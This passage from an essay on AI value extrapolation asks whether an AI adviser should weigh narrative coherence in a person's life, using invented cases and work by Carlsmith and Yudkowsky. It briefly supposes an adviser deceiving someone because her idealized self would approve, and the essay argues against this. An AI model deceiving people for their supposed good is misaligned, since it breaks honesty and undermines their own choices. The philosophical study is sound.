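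The adviser could instead use whatever process Nadia herself favours. She may be torn about that too, and Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that disagrees about voting procedures to vote on the question using the best procedure. Or the adviser could use the process that an idealized Nadia would favour, but too many processes meet this condition. Someone brainwashed into valuing only paperclips could easily approve of the brainwashing, since it led her to value paperclips. Similarly, Nadia would probably approve in hindsight of whichever story had guided her for ten years.

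A defender of narrative might answer that coherence is part of what makes a process ideal. Carlsmith considers a similar claim about logical consistency and asks why it should outrank everything else a person cares about. He thinks more can be said for consistency, and one of his examples suggests that inconsistent preferences can waste money. Francene prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York, and she pays each time to exchange one holiday ticket for the next. She can end up with the ticket she started with and less money. Nadia also pays to travel back and forth, but she gets a summer of teaching and a winter of medicine for her fares. So a person's life story can pull in two directions without her losing anything she would recognise as a waste.

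Carlsmith thinks imagining better-informed selves can be useful. However much they disagree, hardly any of them will want to spend their lives eating bricks, and a person can learn from what most of them reject. Nadia's would probably all tell her not to leave the ward without notice. He concludes that such selves have as much authority as the actual person chooses to give them, and that she has to create herself partly through her own decisions.

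### Four uses of a life story

An adviser could use a person's life story to decide between her ideals, to rule out futures she could not recognise as her own, or as evidence of what she values. He could also ignore it. Nadia is only one kind of person, so it helps to try each use on three other invented people.

Ivo builds boats and volunteers for a mountain rescue team that has just offered him a full-time job. He is Episodic and, like Strawson, doesn't think of his life as a story. Rosa's family taught her that a daughter looks after whoever needs her, and at 45 she sincerely wants to be the person they can all rely on. She also wishes she were a land surveyor. Hanna is a partner in the law firm her grandfather founded. She is proud of the firm but longs to start a life that has nothing to do with it.

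| Use of the life story | Nadia | Ivo | Rosa | Hanna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding between ideals | A tie, or a result that depends on the scoring | Judges him by a standard he does not hold | Favours the role her family gave her | Favours the firm |
| Ruling out futures | Leaves both ideals standing | Has little to work with | May exclude surveying | May exclude the new life |
| Evidence of values | Helps, without choosing | Helps less than watching what he does | Can reveal pressure as well as love | Shows what she is tired of |
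| No use | Ignores promises and experience | Loses little | Hides the pressure | Respects her wish but may repeat old mistakes |

Coherence could not choose between Nadia's ideals, and using it to decide does more damage in the other cases. Someone could write a biography of Ivo and continue it in two ways, but Ivo would have no reason to care which continuation scored higher. Rosa has spent decades caring for relatives, and her only history in surveying is a course she abandoned, so almost any scorer would favor caregiving. Her long history of caregiving is also partly a result of the pressure on her. In *Constructive Alignment* (2026), Kanwal and Tran review evidence that acting on a preference can strengthen it, and that people persist in failing courses of action because of what they have already put into them. If that happened to Rosa, a rule that rewards continuity would count the effect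 of the pressure as a reason to keep yielding to it.

Kanwal and Tran argue that designers should ask how an AI system changes people's preferences over time, and they want those changes to remain coherent, among other requirements. This is sensible if it means a system should not leave people confused. But they also want people to endorse the changes on reflection, and in Hanna's case the two requirements could conflict. If she has thought about leaving for two years and still wants to, her endorsement should count for more than how well the change fits the previous twenty years.

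Using the story only to rule things out is more cautious. It would protect people from futures like one Carlsmith imagines, in which a version of him with a brain the size of a galaxy wants to fill the world with tiny mirrored machines that compute something the present Carlsmith has no concept for. The enhanced Carlsmith insists that creating happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake, but an adviser who excluded whatever the present person could not recognise as her own would choose the puppies.

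Yudkowsky proposes a similar asymmetry, though in his version the distant selves do the warning. He suggests that a future self people can't understand should have strong power to stop them from doing things and very little power to make them do things. If people's distant descendants prize cheesecake for unknown reasons, the AI should perhaps prevent the destruction of cheesecakes but not urge everyone to eat more. He later decided that such rules belonged to one possible future arrangement, not to the starting procedure, because they might make the designers' mistakes too hard to correct.

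Giving the present self a veto has the opposite danger. Yudkowsky asks whether the past should be able to veto the future, and imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. He thinks even most abolitionists would have been disgusted by interracial marriage. Similarly, Rosa may say that people like her don't become surveyors. An adviser who took this as proof that surveying didn't fit who she really is would be enforcing what her family taught her.

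The adviser can avoid this by asking whether Rosa could accept each step towards the new life, even if that life doesn't resemble her past. She could take an evening class, find that she enjoys it, and start turning down some of her brother's requests. Hanna's break also passes this test, since she can explain why she wants one. But the altruist who reads the persuasive novel may also accept every step towards a life that appals her today. So when a future doesn't fit a person's life story, the adviser has reason to ask them about it, but rarely enough reason to rule it out.

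The story is most useful as evidence. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) that a ranking of preferences does not record why anyone holds them. If someone puts her career before her relationships, the ranking looks the same whether she is ambitious or under pressure from other people. Rosa's choices look the same whether she is devoted or has no other choice, but her story might include that she gave up her course at 19 when her father fell ill, and that nobody asked her brothers to give up theirs.

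Kanwal and Tran cite feminist and critical race scholars who argue that unequal power shapes what people want, including how much care and obedience they think they owe. Rosa may therefore tell a story in which she never much wanted to be a surveyor. The adviser can compare that story with what she does when no relative is watching, or ask what she would say to a niece in the same position. He should be just as careful not to assume that her devotion isn't her own. Someone can learn devotion under pressure and still value it, and Rosa might resent an adviser who was sure she needed rescuing.

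Coherence has almost no role when an adviser uses a life story as evidence. The remark about Rosa's brothers is informative because it fits badly with the rest of what she says about her family, and a more coherent story would have left it out. The adviser should therefore pay attention to details that don't fit, which an adviser scoring for coherence would mark down.

Evidence about a person's values can also come from outside a life story. Edelman and colleagues describe a method, developed by Klingefjord and others, in which a language model interviews people about a difficult choice and asks what they pay attention to when they make it, in order to get past slogans. For example, people who began by quoting the Bible against abortion turned out to care that a frightened girl could talk to a mentor with more life experience. The method would suit Ivo, who may notice that on a mountain he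 watches the injured person's face while his colleagues watch the ropes, and that he has never cared so much about the buyer of a boat. He can take that into account without deciding what it means for his life as a whole.

An adviser who ignored life stories entirely would avoid every bias in their favour, and Ivo would lose very little. Nadia would lose more, because the adviser would not know about her promise to the children or how she copes in a crisis. Rosa would lose most, since the adviser could not tell from her present wishes alone where the pressure came from. Even Hanna, who wants to leave her past behind, could benefit from an adviser who knows about it. If she left law because she could not bear working for her family, an adviser who did not know this might suggest working at her cousin's hotel.

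### A rule for some people only

One response to Ivo's case is to use narrative coherence only for people who live by stories. The adviser would apply the narrative rule to Nadia and a different one to Ivo. The proposal fits Strawson's claim that people differ in this respect, but the adviser would need a way to tell who lives by stories.

He could ask them, but Strawson's four tendencies can occur separately, so an answer about one would not settle the others. The way he asked would matter too. Kanwal and Tran summarise research showing that people often form preferences while being asked about them, so their answers vary with the wording, the order of the questions, and whether they are choosing, rating or naming a price. The same is probably true of questions about stories. An adviser who begins with "How did you come to be here?" will find more storytellers than one who begins with "What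 do you like about your work?" If people can become more or less Episodic with age, Nadia could also fall under one rule at 41 and another at 60, even if nothing about medicine or teaching had changed.

Even if the adviser could perfectly identify the people who live by stories, it wouldn't follow that he should choose for them by the quality of their stories. A man may plan each day around his horoscope, but a friend who cared about him would not choose his career from a star chart. The defender of narrative can fairly object that a life story, unlike a horoscope, contains the person's own reasons and experiences. But the adviser can use those as evidence whether or not they form a good plot. To give the plot itself weight, he has to assume that a more coherent life is better for people who live by stories. That is the ethical Narrativity thesis, limited to some people. The limit makes the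 thesis more plausible, but the rule relies on it without supporting it.

People can also wish they were a different type. Nadia might constantly tell stories about herself and wish she could simply enjoy a summer. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, an extrapolation should include only the desires and aspects of a person that she would want included. The adviser could therefore ask Nadia whether her life story should count, which seems better than sorting her into a type. If she says she wants her life to hang together, he can count that among the things she values, along with her patients and the children. If Ivo says he doesn't care, the adviser can leave it out.

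Even this does not avoid Carlsmith's problem. One of his examples is Harriet, who wants a colleague to fail and wishes she didn't. Most people would side with the wish, but Carlsmith asks why a desire about another desire should have authority over it. The question seems unimportant in Harriet's case because few would defend her spite. It matters for Nadia because neither longing for her summers to lead somewhere nor wanting to stop thinking that way is a vice. If she has both wishes, asking her whether the story should count may produce another tie.

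### Giving the question back

Yudkowsky did not expect his procedure to answer everything. Where humanity's future depends on decisions people have not yet made, he wanted the AI to keep their options open and wait. If it found too much spread and muddle at an early stage, it should leave the problem pending and call a programmer rather than guess. He accepted that "there is nothing which humanity can be said to 'want'" might be the correct result. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a proposal for AI that supports human flourishing, goes further by not assuming that flourishing extrapolates to a single coherent endpoint.

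An adviser who took the same attitude to Nadia would not score her stories. He might write her a note like this:

> You want both lives, and I have found no fact about either that would make you stop wanting the other. You will miss being trusted at three in the morning if you go, and seeing how the children turn out if you stay. The hospital may not take you back if you resign, so you could ask about a year's leave first. If you don't reply, they will assume you are staying.

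The note reports the tie truthfully. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes fixed standards of accuracy and honesty for AI, criticises Yudkowsky's proposal for being "volitional all the way down". If an AI did only what idealized people would want, it would deceive them whenever it concluded that they would approve of a kind deception. An adviser might believe that Nadia would be happier if he told her that the homecoming story fitted the facts better, and that she would thank him at 60. Under the paper's standards, he still should not tell her that.

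Yudkowsky had another reason for leaving such decisions to people. He thought an AI would hurt them by arguing with them, or even by showing them its reasoning, because they ought to work out their own philosophies. If they always consulted their wiser selves, they might one day hear that the only method they knew was to consult their wiser selves. This argument seems too strong in Nadia's case, because she could read the note without losing her ability to think. It is a better argument against an adviser who tells her every spring which job to take.

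London and Mohseni's *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) proves that, under broad conditions, a person who is uncertain about her own values should expect to gain by refining them before she chooses. Refining, in their sense, means noticing that an option she has treated as one thing could be several. In their example, an arborist and a baker quarrel over a rare orange until they notice that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind.

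An example with invented numbers shows why this helps Nadia. Suppose she rates staying on the ward and moving to the village at 6 out of 10 each. She then realises that if she moves, she could either teach all week or teach for three days and run a clinic for two. She expects that after some thought she will rate one of these at 8 and the other at 4, but she can't yet tell which. If she moved without thinking and was equally likely to end up in either arrangement, she could expect (8 + 4) ÷ 2 = 6. If she thinks first, she can pick the better arrangement and get 8. With other figures, she would still gain on average as long as her present rating equals the average of what she expects to find and the arrangements might differ in value.

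The argument leaves out what could be lost by waiting, and the hospital wants an answer by spring. London and Mohseni also say that their results concern people who are making their existing commitments more precise. They do not cover experiences that transform what someone cares about, so the theorem helps Nadia more than it helps Hanna.

A helper can also look for a new value instead of a new arrangement. Edelman and colleagues discuss the idea that when two values conflict, a person may find a third that explains when each should come first. For example, respect for the person one is talking to can explain when to be honest and when to be tactful. Nadia would need a more decisive value than "looking after people". If she valued "being where nobody else can do the work", she would go to the village in a winter when the school had no teacher and the ward was fully staffed, and otherwise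 stay in the city. If she found on reflection that she had cared about this all along, she would have an answer each year, though her life would not fit the story of the doctor who never left or the teacher who went home.

She might also accept it only because it sounds neat. Edelman and colleagues warn that a long conversation makes it hard to tell the values a user brought from the ones a system suggested and the user did not challenge. The adviser would do better to ask Nadia which winters she has regretted spending in the city, and let her look for the pattern.

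He has no established method to use instead of giving the question back. Tzeng and Dignum (2025) report in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* that researchers have not agreed on how to model conflicting values or resolve the conflicts. But giving the question back has drawbacks. Some people cannot answer it, like the patient in a coma whose family disagrees, and somebody then has to decide using what she said and did. Others are tired of deciding and want help. Rosa might hear "it's up to you" as one more job her family has left to her.

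Leaving the question open also affects the result. Yudkowsky suggests that it should take less agreement to prevent something than to bring about one particular future, and an adviser could follow this by helping Nadia avoid steps that she can't undo. He would then warn her against resigning far more often than against staying, because she can stay without taking any formal step. But staying also has effects she can't undo, since each year the children she knows grow up and the school may hire someone permanent. An adviser who leaves the decision to Nadia should tell her this too, because if she hasn't replied by spring, the hospital will put her on the winter rota.
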